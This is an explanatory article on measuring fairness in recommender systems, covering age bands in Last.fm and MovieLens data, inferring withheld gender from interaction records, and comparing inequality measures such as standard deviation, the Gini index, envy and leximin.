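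The choice of age bands has also affected published results. Ekstrand and colleagues found significant differences between age groups on Last.fm 360K, but no steady trend. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* tested the dataset with three sets of age bands. The p-value is the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if recommendation quality were unrelated to age.

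| Method | Bands | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Same bands as Ekstrand and colleagues | 1–17, 18–24, 25–34, 35–44, 45–49, 50–55, 56+ | 0.0000005 |
| Similar range of ages in each band | 1–15, 16–30, 31–44, 45–58, 59–72, 73–86, 87+ | 0.0002 |
| Similar number of users in each band | 1–18, 19–20, 21–22, 23–24, 25–27, 28–33, 34+ | 0.00001 |

Quality is related to age with all three sets of age bands, so the basic finding does not depend on which bands are used. But the p-values differ by a factor of more than 300, so a smaller dataset might have produced a significant result with one set and not another. The steady decline in quality with age appeared when the bands had similar numbers of users.

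Six of the seven bands with equal numbers of listeners cover people under 34, and the last groups 35-year-olds with 70-year-olds. The decline is therefore good evidence that listeners in their early thirties got worse recommendations than teenagers did, but it cannot show whether quality kept falling after 34. The bands with equal age ranges separate older listeners but contain few of them.

Last.fm 360K records exact ages, so the researchers could try different age bands. They could not do this with MovieLens 1M, which records only the band each user chose. An analyst can merge these bands but not split them. The bands are also uneven, with one covering ages 25 to 34 and another only 45 to 49. The file stores each band as a number, such as 1 for "Under 18" and 18 for "18–24", so a program that read these codes as ages would treat every user under 18 as a one-year-old.

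Exact ages are also more useful than age bands when a log covers many years. A Last.fm profile has one current age, which the site updates automatically, and McGill University notes that its dataset uses the age at the time of collection. LFM-2b has plays from February 2005 to March 2020, so a listener who was 30 at the end was 15 at the beginning. A researcher with an exact age and a collection date can work out roughly how old someone was when they played a song, but an age band is usually too coarse for this.

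### Keeping age continuous

With exact ages, a researcher can also relate effectiveness to age without using bands, most simply by fitting a straight line. For the six users above, the fitted P@10 rises by only 0.02 for every ten years of age, and Spearman's rho between age and P@10 is 0.21. Both figures make age look almost irrelevant, because the rise in P@10 up to the thirties and the fall after the forties nearly cancel out.

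The method therefore has to allow for a curve as well as avoid bands. One option is a moving average, which averages over the three youngest users, then drops the youngest and adds the next oldest, and so on. This gives 0.27, 0.40, 0.47 and 0.43, which shows the rise and the start of the fall. Six users are far too few for a reliable curve, but the same procedure would work well on the hundreds of thousands of Last.fm users with a recorded age.

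More elaborate models fit a smooth curve for age while adjusting for other characteristics, such as how much a person listens. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* used a similar model, an explainable boosting machine. It predicts each user's NDCG by adding separate contributions from usage, age, gender and other attributes. The model can take exact ages, but the researchers gave it age bands.

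A curve is harder to summarise than a gap between two groups, and a company or regulator may need a single number. One option is the difference between the curve's highest and lowest points within the age range of most users. Another is to keep age bands but choose them before seeing the results, then report whether other reasonable bands would change the conclusion. The second option is less precise but much easier to explain, and it stops researchers from picking the bands that give the most convenient answer.

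### The choices in one study

In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela and colleagues made several such decisions before measuring fairness. They wanted to combine three attributes in each dataset, so they removed users missing any of the three. They also excluded minors from the film and music data to avoid processing children's data, and dropped implausible values, such as ages over 100 and more than 60 years of work experience. Then they regrouped most of the attributes.

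| Attribute | Groups in the study |
|---|---|
| Age (MovieLens 1M and LFM-1b) | 18–24, 25–49, 50 or over |
| Occupation (MovieLens 1M) | Working, non-working |
| Country (LFM-1b) | Five groups based on continents |
| Degree (JobRec) | High school, college, university |
| Experience (JobRec) | Up to 5 years, 5 to 10, over 10 |
| Field of study (JobRec) | Six fields |

The study had to do some regrouping because MovieLens 1M has two genders, six adult age bands and 20 specific occupations. These would make 240 possible groups for 620 test users, an average of fewer than three people per group. The study's categories reduced this to 12 groups.

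The categories also combine people whose circumstances differ. "Non-working" covers students, homemakers, and retired and unemployed people, while "working" covers everyone from farmers to executives. MovieLens 1M has a single code for occupations that are "other" or not specified, so removing people with an unspecified occupation also removes anyone whose job was not on the list. In JobRec, "university" covers everything from a bachelor's degree to a PhD. If a job recommender worked well for people with bachelor's degrees and badly for people with PhDs, the group's average could look normal.

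The age bands follow a UK census classification, but Last.fm's members are much younger than a national population. Among LFM-1b users who gave an age, the median was 23 and three quarters were 28 or younger. The band for people aged 50 or over therefore contains few listeners, which makes its average much less certain than those of the other bands.

Grouping countries by continent may hide differences in recommendation quality between countries. On Last.fm 360K, *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* found that users from countries with many users in the dataset got better recommendations. It did not find the same trend when it ordered countries by national income. In LFM-1b, 10,255 users come from the United States and 3,886 from Brazil, and Rampisela and colleagues put both countries in the same group. If the pattern also holds in LFM-1b,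 recommendations for American and Brazilian listeners differ in quality, and comparing continents cannot reveal this.

Missing values had an even larger effect on who was in the study. Only 38 percent of LFM-1b users gave their age, so requiring an age removed at least 62 percent of users. After further filters for activity and dates, 16,611 of the 120,322 users (14 percent) remained in the test. Recommendations were fairly equal across groups for those 16,611 people, but there is no evidence in the study on whether this holds for the others.

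This filtering could have changed the recommendations from the two collaborative filtering recommenders that the study also tested, because a system can't learn from people who are removed before training. If people who withhold their age have distinctive tastes, users who share those tastes but gave their age may get worse recommendations than they would on the full service.

### What old film and music data can tell us now

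MovieLens 1M users joined in 2000, and those who were 18 to 24 then are now in their forties or have just turned 50. They rated films on a research website before video streaming was common. Their ratings cannot show whether a streaming service in 2026 serves women worse than men, because the catalogue, the users and the recommender have all changed.

The Last.fm data are newer but cover an unusual set of listeners. Schedl built LFM-1b by taking the site's 250 most popular tags, finding the top artists for each, and collecting those artists' top fans. This gave 465,000 active users, from whom he drew 120,322 at random. People who seldom played music had little chance of being included. MovieLens has a similar bias because all its users in these releases have rated at least 20 films, so newcomers are scarce in both sources.

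Results depend on how the test is done, even on the same dataset. On MovieLens 1M, *Stairway to Fairness* found differences between groups that were consistent with chance, while *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* found highly significant differences by age and gender. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the second study tested all 6,040 users in turn instead of 620 and so could detect much smaller gaps. However, it held out a fifth of each user's ratings without regard to date, so information about the future may have leaked into the training data. The two studies also used different recommenders.

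The gender difference on Last.fm 360K was significant for NDCG over a list of 1,000 recommendations, but not for two other measures that depend mostly on items near the top. Few listeners would look at 1,000 recommendations, so a difference that appears only over the whole list may matter little to them.

Old data are more useful for studying methods. If two fairness measures disagree about the same recommendations on MovieLens 1M, they are not interchangeable, however old the films are. Similarly, Ekstrand and colleagues' resampling experiment gives the operators of a modern service good reason to check whether a shortage of women in their own training data contributes to a gender gap. Only current records can show whether that service has a gap and how large it is.

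## Can missing attributes be inferred?

A service that has current records but doesn't know its users' genders can try to predict them, most easily from first names. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied gender bias in the candidates that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, find for vacancies. About 41 percent of the people in the CV database had stated their gender. The researchers used first names to assign a gender to another 36 percent, and the remaining 23 percent stayed unknown. An outsider with a public log of films or songs has no names and has to predict gender from the interaction records.

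### Predicting gender from what people watch

The usual way to infer gender is to train a classifier on the ratings of users whose gender is known. The classifier learns which ratings are more common among women or men, then uses those patterns to predict the gender of other users. In *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 630 people about which genres women and men prefer. They then counted how often each user's films belonged to "male" genres, such as action and war, or "female" ones, such as romance. Classifiers that used both the counts and the ratings predicted gender better than those that used ratings alone.

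Roy and colleagues also list earlier results. One team predicted gender from ratings with 80 percent accuracy. Others reported accuracies of 85 to 95 percent for various traits predicted from Facebook likes, and up to 80 percent for traits such as age and gender predicted from search queries. Researchers have also inferred gender, age and occupation from recommendation lists combined with a system's internal data, and *Gender In Gender Out* (2022) examined whether such attributes can be inferred from the lists alone.

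An accuracy of 80 percent is less impressive when one group is much larger than the other. Men make up 72 percent of MovieLens 1M users, so a program that labelled every user a man would be right 72 percent of the time.

### What wrong labels do to a gap

Suppose a service has 1,000 women with an average P@10 of 0.20 and 1,000 men with an average of 0.40, so the true gap is 0.20. A classifier mislabels a random 20 percent of each group. The people it labels as women are 800 women and 200 men, with an average of 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.24. The people it labels as men average 0.36, so the measured gap is 0.12.

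With two equal groups and the same error rate e in both, the measured gap is on average (1 − 2e) times the true one. As with randomised response, a researcher who knows e can correct for it, here by dividing the measured gap of 0.12 by 0.6 to get 0.2. But she needs true labels for at least a sample of users to estimate e, and the correction works only if the errors are unrelated to how well the recommender serves people.

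That is doubtful when the classifier and the recommender learn from the same records. Suppose half of the women score 0.4 and half score 0, while half of the men score 0.6 and half score 0.2. The averages are the same as before. The table shows what happens if the classifier still gets 20 percent of each group wrong, but not always at random.

| Who gets the wrong label | "Women" | "Men" | Measured gap |
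|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A random 20% of each group | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Well-served women and badly served men | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Badly served women and well-served men | 0.32 | 0.28 | −0.04 |

The same error rate can exaggerate the gap or reverse it. Exaggeration is plausible if the recommender has learned mostly from men, because it will then give good recommendations to women with typically male tastes, whom a classifier is most likely to mistake for men. Errors can also hide a gap. Short records tend to produce poor recommendations, so a classifier that labels users with short records as men by default will move badly served women into the men's average.

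### FairLISA: learning from users without labels

The filters described earlier, which correct a recommender by hiding gender in a user's embedding, normally learn only from users whose gender is known. *FairLISA* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also trains them on users whose gender is unknown, without assigning those users a gender.

For labelled users, the filter and a classifier train against each other as before. For an unlabelled user, the filter has an extra term to reduce, which makes the classifier as uncertain as possible:

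p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

where p is the classifier's probability that the user is a woman. With natural logarithms, this is −0.33 when p is 0.9 and −0.69 when p is 0.5, so reducing it pushes p towards 0.5. It is also −0.33 when p is 0.1, which is why the method doesn't need to know the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens 1M and on a dataset of school test results. The table shows the film results for LightGCN, a recommender that learns from the network linking users and films. An AUC of 0.5 means that a new classifier predicts the attribute no better than chance. The last column is the root mean squared error of the predicted ratings, in stars.

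| Method | AUC, gender | AUC, age | Rating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.711 | 0.705 | 0.830 |
| ComFair (labelled users only) | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.870 |
| FairGo (labelled users only) | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.866 |
| FairGNN (predicts missing labels) | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.865 |
| FairLISA | 0.527 | 0.529 | 0.856 |

FairLISA's lead over FairGNN in this table is too small to matter, since the AUC for gender on this dataset varies by about 0.02 by chance. The evidence for FairLISA is stronger when labels are scarce. With 95 percent of the labels missing, it improved on FairGNN by up to 8 percent, while several competitors did no better than using no filter. Even so, FairLISA's term for labelled users affected the results more than its term for unlabelled users.

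The method also assumes that the filtered embeddings of labelled and unlabelled users have the same distribution. That may hold if researchers hide labels at random. It is less likely on a real service, where people who withhold their gender may behave differently, as they did on Last.fm 360K. A classifier trained only on users who gave their gender may not predict it accurately for those who didn't.

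### Preparing for the worst labelling errors

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Recommendations with Limited Sensitive Attributes*, do guess the missing labels, but their method allows for the guesses being wrong. They define unfairness as the difference between the average ratings that the system predicts for women and for men. The method, distributionally robust fair optimisation, works as follows:

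1. Train a classifier on labelled users and guess everyone else's gender.
2. Estimate the classifier's error rate for each gender, using labelled users kept out of its training.
3. Define a range of possible groupings around the guessed one. If the error rate for women is 20 percent, the range includes every way of moving up to 20 percent of the women's total weight to other interactions in the data.
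4. Find the grouping in this range that makes the gap largest, adjust the recommender to reduce that gap, and repeat.

In symbols, if q̂ is an interaction's weight in the guessed group and q̃ its weight in an alternative, the range contains every alternative for which

½ × (sum of |q̃ − q̂| over all interactions) ≤ error rate

Shi and colleagues prove that the true grouping lies within this range if the classifier predicts the correct overall shares of women and men. The guarantee holds no matter which users the classifier mislabels, even if its errors depend on how well the recommender serves them.

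They tested the method on MovieLens 1M and on video data from Tenrec, hiding the gender of a random share of users. The table shows the gap in average predicted ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | MovieLens, 10% known | MovieLens, 50% known | Tenrec, 10% known | Tenrec, 50% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.0068 | 0.0068 |
| Correct for labelled users only | 0.0159 | 0.0058 | 0.0053 | 0.0053 |
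| Treat guesses as true | 0.0095 | 0.0038 | 0.0073 | 0.0073 |
| Replace uncertain guesses at random | 0.0082 | 0.0056 | 0.0073 | 0.0074 |
| Distributionally robust method | 0.0034 | 0.0011 | 0.0019 | 0.0013 |
| Use everyone's true gender | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

On Tenrec, where gender was harder to predict, treating the guesses as true was slightly worse than doing nothing. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues deliberately flipped labels. Once more than 20 percent of the guesses were wrong, treating them as true was no better than ignoring the unlabelled users. The robust method did better and raised the error in predicted ratings by only 1 or 2 percent.

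But the original gaps were small, and a gap in predicted ratings is not the same as a gap in service. Women in the filtered MovieLens data gave slightly more positive ratings than men, 58.7 percent against 56.6 percent, which may explain most of the original gap of 0.0225. The researchers also excluded users with short histories, using a threshold of 50 interactions, because gender is easier to predict from a long record. The results therefore don't show how the method works for new users.

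Planning for the worst case is also less useful for measuring a gap than for training a recommender. In the example with a measured gap of 0.12, suppose the researcher knows only that scores lie between 0 and 1. With a 20 percent error rate, each group's true average could be up to 0.2 higher or lower than measured, so the true gap could be anywhere from −0.28 to 0.52.

### Asking language models to guess

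Both of these methods need some users' true labels for training. Xin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs*, tried to work without any labels. They first had a language model, Llama 3 8B, describe several imaginary people with different ages, professions and cultural backgrounds. They then prompted the model to answer as each persona, guessing a user's gender from a list of what the user had watched or played and giving a brief reason. Finally, they had the model review all the guesses and summarize the reasoning.

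The method reconciles the answers by learning a confusion matrix for each persona, a table of how often that persona mistakes women for men and men for women. If a persona labels 40 percent of women as men, for example, its answer of "man" is weak evidence. Personas with similar descriptions get similar matrices. The system uses the reconciled answers and the written reasons to split each user's embedding into a part that carries information about gender and a part that doesn't. It makes recommendations from the second part.

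Xin and colleagues compared the guesses with the true labels and with clusters of users who had similar embeddings. The last row of the table is a simple benchmark. For Last.fm 360K, this benchmark is an estimate based on the scores of random labels.

| Source of the labels | Correct, MovieLens 1M | Correct, Last.fm 360K |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 51% | 50% |
| Three clustering methods | 57–59% | 52–63% |
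| One persona | 72% | 70% |
| Majority vote of the personas | 76% | 72% |
| "Man" for everyone | 72% | About 74% |

The personas did far better than chance or clustering. Compared with labelling everyone a man, they did barely better on MovieLens and slightly worse on Last.fm. Their guesses are still more useful than a constant answer because they identify some of the women. The published scores imply that the majority vote correctly labelled about 59 percent of the women and 83 percent of the men on MovieLens. Only 58 percent of the people it labelled as women were women. If the errors were random, a gender gap measured with these labels would be about 42 percent as large as the real one.

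The full method uses more than a majority vote. With matrix factorisation on MovieLens, it reduced the AUC for gender from 0.716 to 0.597, while NDCG over 20 films hardly changed (0.231 to 0.230). On Last.fm 360K, the AUC fell only from 0.673 to 0.631 and NDCG dropped from 0.171 to 0.154. Xin and colleagues report better fairness than every competitor, but they gave cluster labels to methods that normally need real labels, so the comparison doesn't show how well those methods would do with real ones.

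Another weakness is that the reconciliation step assumes that, once a user's true gender is fixed, a persona's answer doesn't depend on what the user watched. Xin and colleagues acknowledge this assumption as a limitation. It is hard to believe, because the list of films is the only information about the user that the persona is given. In one example, the model inferred that a user was a woman because the user had watched Disney films and romances but no action films. If every persona relies on that stereotype, they will all classify a woman who loves action films as a man, and their agreement will make the error look reliable.

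All three methods still need true labels for testing. Zhang and colleagues and Xin and colleagues used these labels to train and score the classifiers used to detect leaked attributes, and Shi and colleagues used everyone's gender to calculate the final gap. A service with no labels could run the multi-persona method but would have no direct way to check whether it worked.

### Groups based on behaviour

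Instead of using gender, researchers can compare groups that are visible in the interaction records. *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares the most active 5 percent of Amazon customers with everyone else, defining activity in three ways. It uses purchases of beauty products, groceries and health products. The table shows the NDCG of one recommender, NeuMF, on the grocery data.

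| How the top 5% were chosen | Top 5% | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Number of purchases | 0.683 | 0.361 |
| Total spending | 0.640 | 0.366 |
| Most expensive purchase | 0.515 | 0.381 |

These gaps are much larger than most gender gaps in the literature. Part of the difference may come from the test, which mixed each customer's held-out purchases with 100 random products. Someone with more held-out purchases has more chances of a hit near the top, even if the ranking is random. But a random ranking would score below 0.1 for a customer with either one or ten held-out purchases, so this effect can explain only a small part of a gap of 0.32.

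Li and colleagues then chose new top-ten lists from the recommender's longer lists while limiting the gap between the groups. For customers grouped by number of purchases, NDCG rose from 0.361 to 0.392 for the less active majority and fell from 0.683 to 0.500 for the top 5 percent. The overall average rose slightly, from 0.389 to 0.401. Whether this is fairer is debatable, since the active customers lost far more per person than the others gained.

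A clustering algorithm can find groups that nobody defined in advance. *Group Fairness in Recommendation Systems* (dos Santos and Comarela, 2025) compared clusters with conventional groups, using samples of 300 users from MovieLens 1M and from a dataset of Amazon books. It measured the variance of the groups' average prediction errors. On MovieLens, this variance was higher for clusters than for groups based on gender, age or activity with two of the three recommenders. With one of those two, it was 0.0062 for clusters and 0.0043 for gender.

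This is weak evidence of hidden unfairness. The researchers chose this clustering method over another partly because it showed more unfairness, and the smallest of the five MovieLens clusters had only 18 people. The clusters also depended on sensitive attributes, because the algorithm used gender and age along with the number of ratings.

Grouping users by behaviour helps a service find problems it can fix, such as poor recommendations for newcomers. These groups cannot replace gender or ethnicity, because light and heavy users can include much the same mix of people. On Last.fm 360K, women were only slightly more likely than men to be among the least active listeners, so comparing light and heavy listeners reveals very little about gender differences. Xin and colleagues' figures show that clusters of similar embeddings also matched gender poorly. A service could close every gap between such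 groups and still serve one ethnic group worse than another within each of them.

### Creating the data that users withheld

Inferring a missing attribute raises a more basic problem than accuracy, because a user who left the gender field blank may have done so deliberately. Roy and colleagues treat gender prediction as an attack on privacy, and they list advertisers, banks, insurers and criminals among the possible attackers. A fairness team would use much the same technique with better intentions, but its table of names and probable genders would be just as useful to a thief. European law would also restrict the processing of inferred ethnicity or religion.

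Inference also puts people in categories they may reject. A classifier trained only on the labels "female" and "male" can never label a non-binary user correctly, however much data it has. Kaya and Bogers call the restricted gender options in their data reductive, and Pinney and colleagues cite critiques of automatic gender recognition such as *The Misgendering Machines*. Inference may also reinforce the stereotypes it relies on. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of methods for incomplete data, warns that estimating missing attributes might amplify existing bias and calls for guidelines on responsible inference.

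One reply is that measuring a gap between groups doesn't require labelling anyone. Suppose a service knows from census figures that 80 percent of its users in one district belong to an ethnic minority, compared with 20 percent in another. The average P@10 is 0.24 in the first district and 0.36 in the second. If m is the minority's average and r is everyone else's, then:

0.8m + 0.2r = 0.24
0.2m + 0.8r = 0.36

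The solution is m = 0.20 and r = 0.40, a gap of 0.20, which the service has found without guessing any individual's ethnicity. However, the calculation assumes that minority users get equally good recommendations in both districts, and that the same is true of other users. If the first district has more newcomers, the service will mistake the effect of having less data for an effect of ethnicity.

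Correcting a recommender without labelling people is harder, but Shi and colleagues offer a version of their method for users who refuse to have their attributes inferred. It gives these users random labels and removes the limit on how much weight can move, so the recommender has to be fair under any possible grouping of them. In their experiments, the gap stayed relatively small even when many users refused. By contrast, the multi-persona method guesses every user's gender and writes a justification for each guess.

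The reply is therefore convincing about privacy, at least for measurement, as long as the groups are large. It is less convincing for people who reject the categories, because the estimate can only use categories that the census includes.

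## How can fairness be measured from interaction records alone?

Researchers can measure fairness without collecting or inferring sensitive attributes such as gender if they compare individual users instead of groups. They run the usual offline test, compute a score such as P@10 for each test user, and measure how unequal the scores are.

Rampisela and colleagues (2026) argue for attribute-free measures partly because binary gender labels and age bands are problematic. Such measures need no categories, and they also reflect inequality within groups, such as the differences between the three invented women with P@10 scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. They can also include people who withheld their details, such as the LFM-1b users whom *Stairway to Fairness* left out because they had not given an age.

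In practice, many users still go unmeasured. The 2026 study split MovieLens 10M by date and removed users with fewer than five interactions in the training data. Only 1,523 of 49,378 users ended up in the test, so newcomers are scarce in these results too. The measures also don't show who the badly served users are, so whether equality between individuals also protects groups has to be examined separately.

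Most attribute-free measures ignore how similar users are to each other. (Two exceptions, UF and PUF, take similarity into account.)

### Standard deviation and the Gini index

The standard deviation is the typical distance of a user's score from the average:

SD = √(sum of (xᵢ − average)² / n)

The six users in the first example have an average score of 0.5, a standard deviation of √(0.5/6) ≈ 0.29 and a Gini index of 0.32. If every score halved, the standard deviation would also halve because it measures absolute differences, but the Gini index would stay the same because it measures relative differences.

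Leonhardt, Anand and Khosla (2018), in *User Fairness in Recommender Systems*, were early to use the Gini index to measure inequality among individual users. They scored each user by how many of the five films recommended to that user were among the five the system predicted the user would like most. They then applied an algorithm that spreads recommendations over more of the catalogue. With a nearest-neighbour recommender, this raised the share of films recommended to at least one person from 1.6 to 60.5 percent and the Gini index across users from 0.002 to 0.201.

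The first value is close to zero almost by construction, because an unaltered list matches the system's own predictions. It is therefore not evidence that users were equally happy with their films. The increase means that some users lost more of their top predicted films than others did.

### When most users get nothing

The two measures can give opposite answers. Suppose that a share p of n users score 0 and the rest score 1. The number of ordered pairs with one user of each kind is 2 × pn × (1 − p)n, and the scores in each such pair differ by 1. All other pairs have a difference of 0. The scores add up to (1 − p)n, so:

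Gini = 2p(1 − p)n² / (2n × (1 − p)n) = p

SD = √(p(1 − p))

| Share of users who score 0 | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | Undefined |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0 |

Rampisela and colleagues ran a version of this on real datasets. They first gave every user ten items from the hidden part of that user's record, filling any gaps with irrelevant items. They then replaced the lists with irrelevant items only, for 10 percent of users at a time. They expected unfairness to be greatest when half of the users had good lists. The standard deviation peaked there, but the Gini index kept rising until it became undefined. They call this "undesirable" because the index then follows falling effectiveness instead of disparity between users.

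There is a good case for the opposite view, because when 90 percent of users get nothing, the other 10 percent receive all the relevant recommendations. If a tenth of a country's people had all the income, most economists would call the country extremely unequal. The standard deviation is 0.30 whether 10 percent of users get perfect lists and the rest get nothing, or 90 percent get perfect lists and the rest get nothing.

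The disagreement is about whether inequality is absolute or relative. If half of the users score 0, two randomly chosen users have different scores half of the time. If 90 percent score 0, this happens only 18 percent of the time, because most pairs consist of two equally badly served users. Fairness therefore improves by an absolute measure once more than half of the users score 0. Dividing by the average score removes this effect, including for the standard deviation, which then rises from 0.33 when 10 percent of users score 0 to 3 when 90 percent do. The experiment therefore can't show which measure is better, because expecting unfairness to peak when half of the users score 0 already assumes an absolute measure.

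The Gini index behaves oddly when a recommender fails almost everyone. It is 0.999 if only one user in a thousand gets a good list, but undefined if nobody does, even though all users are then equal. For a recommender that hardly works, the value therefore depends on a few chance hits.

This matters because real recommenders often give most users nothing relevant. The table compares two of the 2026 study's seven recommenders on QK-video, the dataset of shared videos. NCL is a neural recommender that learns from the network of users and items.

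| | Item-based nearest neighbours | NCL |
|---|---|---|
| Users with at least one hit | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Average P@10 | 0.0041 | 0.0140 |
| Standard deviation of P@10 | 0.0205 | 0.0376 |
| Gini index of P@10 | 0.962 | 0.879 |

The nearest-neighbour model is the fairest of the seven by standard deviation and the least fair by the Gini index. On all four datasets, the recommender with the lowest average NDCG has the smallest standard deviation of NDCG, and the one with the highest average P@10 has the lowest Gini index of P@10, so neither measure is very informative unless the average is reported with it.

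### How much of the spread is luck?

Part of the inequality between individual scores is noise. On the Last.fm data in the same study, the user-based nearest-neighbour model has an average P@10 of 0.153 and a standard deviation of 0.149. Suppose it served everyone equally well, so that each recommended artist had a 15.3 percent chance of being a hit for any user, independently of the other nine. Some users would get four hits and others none, purely by chance. The standard deviation would be:

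√(0.153 × 0.847 / 10) ≈ 0.114

Even a perfectly equal service would show about three quarters of the observed standard deviation. Its Gini index would be about 0.40, compared with the published 0.51. Chance alone would leave 19 percent of users without a hit, but the actual figure is 29 percent, which is evidence of real differences between users.

Statisticians have a correction for this. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common measures of the spread between groups overstate the true disparity when they ignore sampling noise, especially if some groups are tiny. An individual user is the smallest possible group. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives a remedy that goes back to a 1954 paper by Cochran:

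true variance ≈ observed variance − average sampling variance

If the result is negative, the analyst reports zero. For Last.fm, the observed variance is 0.0221. The sampling variance averages about 0.0120, so more than half of the observed variance would be due to luck. This average is slightly less than 0.114² because users now have different chances of a hit. Subtracting it from the observed variance leaves 0.0101, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.10.

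The calculation depends on the hits being independent, and they probably aren't. The artists on a list tend to resemble each other, so a listener who likes one is more likely to like the rest. Hits then come in clusters, which increases the noise, so real differences explain less of the variation. Short records reduce the noise, because these users have only about eight hidden artists each on average, which limits how many hits anyone can get by luck. Record length also accounts for some of the remaining 0.10, because it caps the P@10 a user can get.

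A more direct check would be to split the data at random several times, retrain the recommender each time, and see whether the same users keep getting low scores. If they do, the inequality is real. If different users are at the bottom each time, most of it is due to chance.

On QK-video, the same formula gives 0.0202 for the nearest-neighbour model and 0.0372 for NCL, almost exactly the standard deviations in the table. With scores this low, the standard deviation adds hardly any information to the average. The nearest-neighbour model looks fair because it produces so few hits. On MovieLens 10M, by contrast, the user-based model has the same average P@10 as on Last.fm, 0.153, but a standard deviation of 0.221, which is much too large to be noise of this kind.

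### Envy

Envy-based measures replace the comparison between two users' scores with a comparison between two lists for the same user. A user's envy of someone else is the extra effectiveness she would have had from that person's list:

envy(u, v) = max(score of v's list for u − score of u's own list for u, 0)

Researchers summarise it in three ways:

- Mean envy is the average of envy(u, v) over all ordered pairs of different users.
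- Mean maximum envy is the average, over users, of each user's largest envy.
- The share of envious users counts those whose largest envy exceeds a tolerance ε, often 0.05.

Take three invented users. Each row gives the P@10 that one user would get from each list.

| | Pia's list | Quinn's list | Rosa's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pia | **0.6** | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Quinn | 0.5 | **0.3** | 0.4 |
| Rosa | 0.0 | 0.1 | **0.2** |

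Quinn would gain 0.2 from Pia's list and 0.1 from Rosa's. Nobody else would gain by swapping. Mean envy is 0.3/6 = 0.05, mean maximum envy is 0.2/3 ≈ 0.07, and one user in three is envious. Rosa has the lowest score but envies nobody, because the other two lists would suit her less than her own.

*Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) defines fairness as the absence of envy, meaning that no user would gain more than ε from anyone else's recommendations. Women and men can receive completely different lists under this rule, as long as each person prefers their own. The rule compares lists from one user's point of view at a time, so it doesn't require a score of 0.3 to mean the same for every user, as the Gini index and the standard deviation do.

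The fairness score depends on how the researcher decides what a user would like. *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (2022) scored lists with the system's own predictions. An ordinary recommender that shows everyone their top predicted items then has an envy and a standard deviation of zero, because by its own predictions no list could be better. Rampisela notes that this makes the score useless for such systems, and uses the hidden interactions instead.

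Even with hidden interactions, a log is poor evidence of whether Quinn would have liked films that the service showed only to Pia. Do and colleagues therefore propose a live audit, which goes beyond existing records. The auditor sometimes shows a user an item the system would have recommended to somebody else and observes the response, while keeping the user's overall experience close to normal. With their settings, the audit needs 41 randomly chosen users and 75 other people's recommendations for each, however large the platform is. If it finds no envy, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that at least 90 percent of users would clearly prefer no more than a tenth of other people's recommendations to their own. The auditor must also make sure that borrowed recommendations don't reveal the other person's interests.

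Allowing a tenth of the other lists to be better is sensible because luck strongly affects the largest envy. On QK-video, 91 percent of the nearest-neighbour model's users were envious. Each had more than 3,500 other lists to compare with, and one accidental hit in any of them was enough to cause envy. The comparisons are also slow, with the envy measures taking about four minutes per recommender on the small Last.fm dataset, compared with less than a hundredth of a second for the Gini index.

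Rampisela's published envy values for the user-based model on Last.fm can't all be right. She reports a mean envy of 0.0897, a mean maximum envy of 0.0025 and a 65 percent share of envious users. The average of each user's largest envy can't be smaller than the average of all envy. Her formula for mean envy gives twice the plain average, but even half of 0.0897 is larger than 0.0025. P@10 also moves in steps of 0.1, so if 65 percent of users are envious, mean maximum envy must be at least 0.065. The numbers for all four datasets would be consistent if the labels of the two averages had been swapped. In that case, the finding that mean maximum envy is too small to tell recommenders apart would apply to mean envy instead.

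### The worst-served users

Another approach is to look only at the users with the lowest scores. Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, connects this with the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people who didn't know what position they would have in society would choose the society whose worst position is best.

The simplest version compares the lowest score that any user receives under each system. It fails in practice because almost every system gives at least one user a score of zero. Diaz compared 21 recommenders on three datasets, of films, beers and books, and all 21 tied on each dataset.

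Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the worst-served users of two systems, then the second-worst if those are equal, and so on until the scores differ. For example, if one system gives four users scores of 0, 0, 0.3 and 0.9 and another gives them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the lowest scores are equal but the second-lowest are 0 and 0.1. Leximin therefore ranks the second system higher, despite its much lower average. In Diaz's tests, leximin left no ties among the recommenders.

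With P@10, however, leximin mostly compares how many users score 0. If 4,000 users score 0 under one system and 3,900 under another, the first difference appears at the 3,901st user from the bottom, and the system with fewer zeros ranks higher. The other scores matter only if both systems have the same number of zeros. When Diaz ranked search systems by P@10, leximin's order was almost identical to the order by share of queries with at least one hit (Kendall's tau was 0.987). Leximin also only ranks systems, so it can't measure how unfair each one is.

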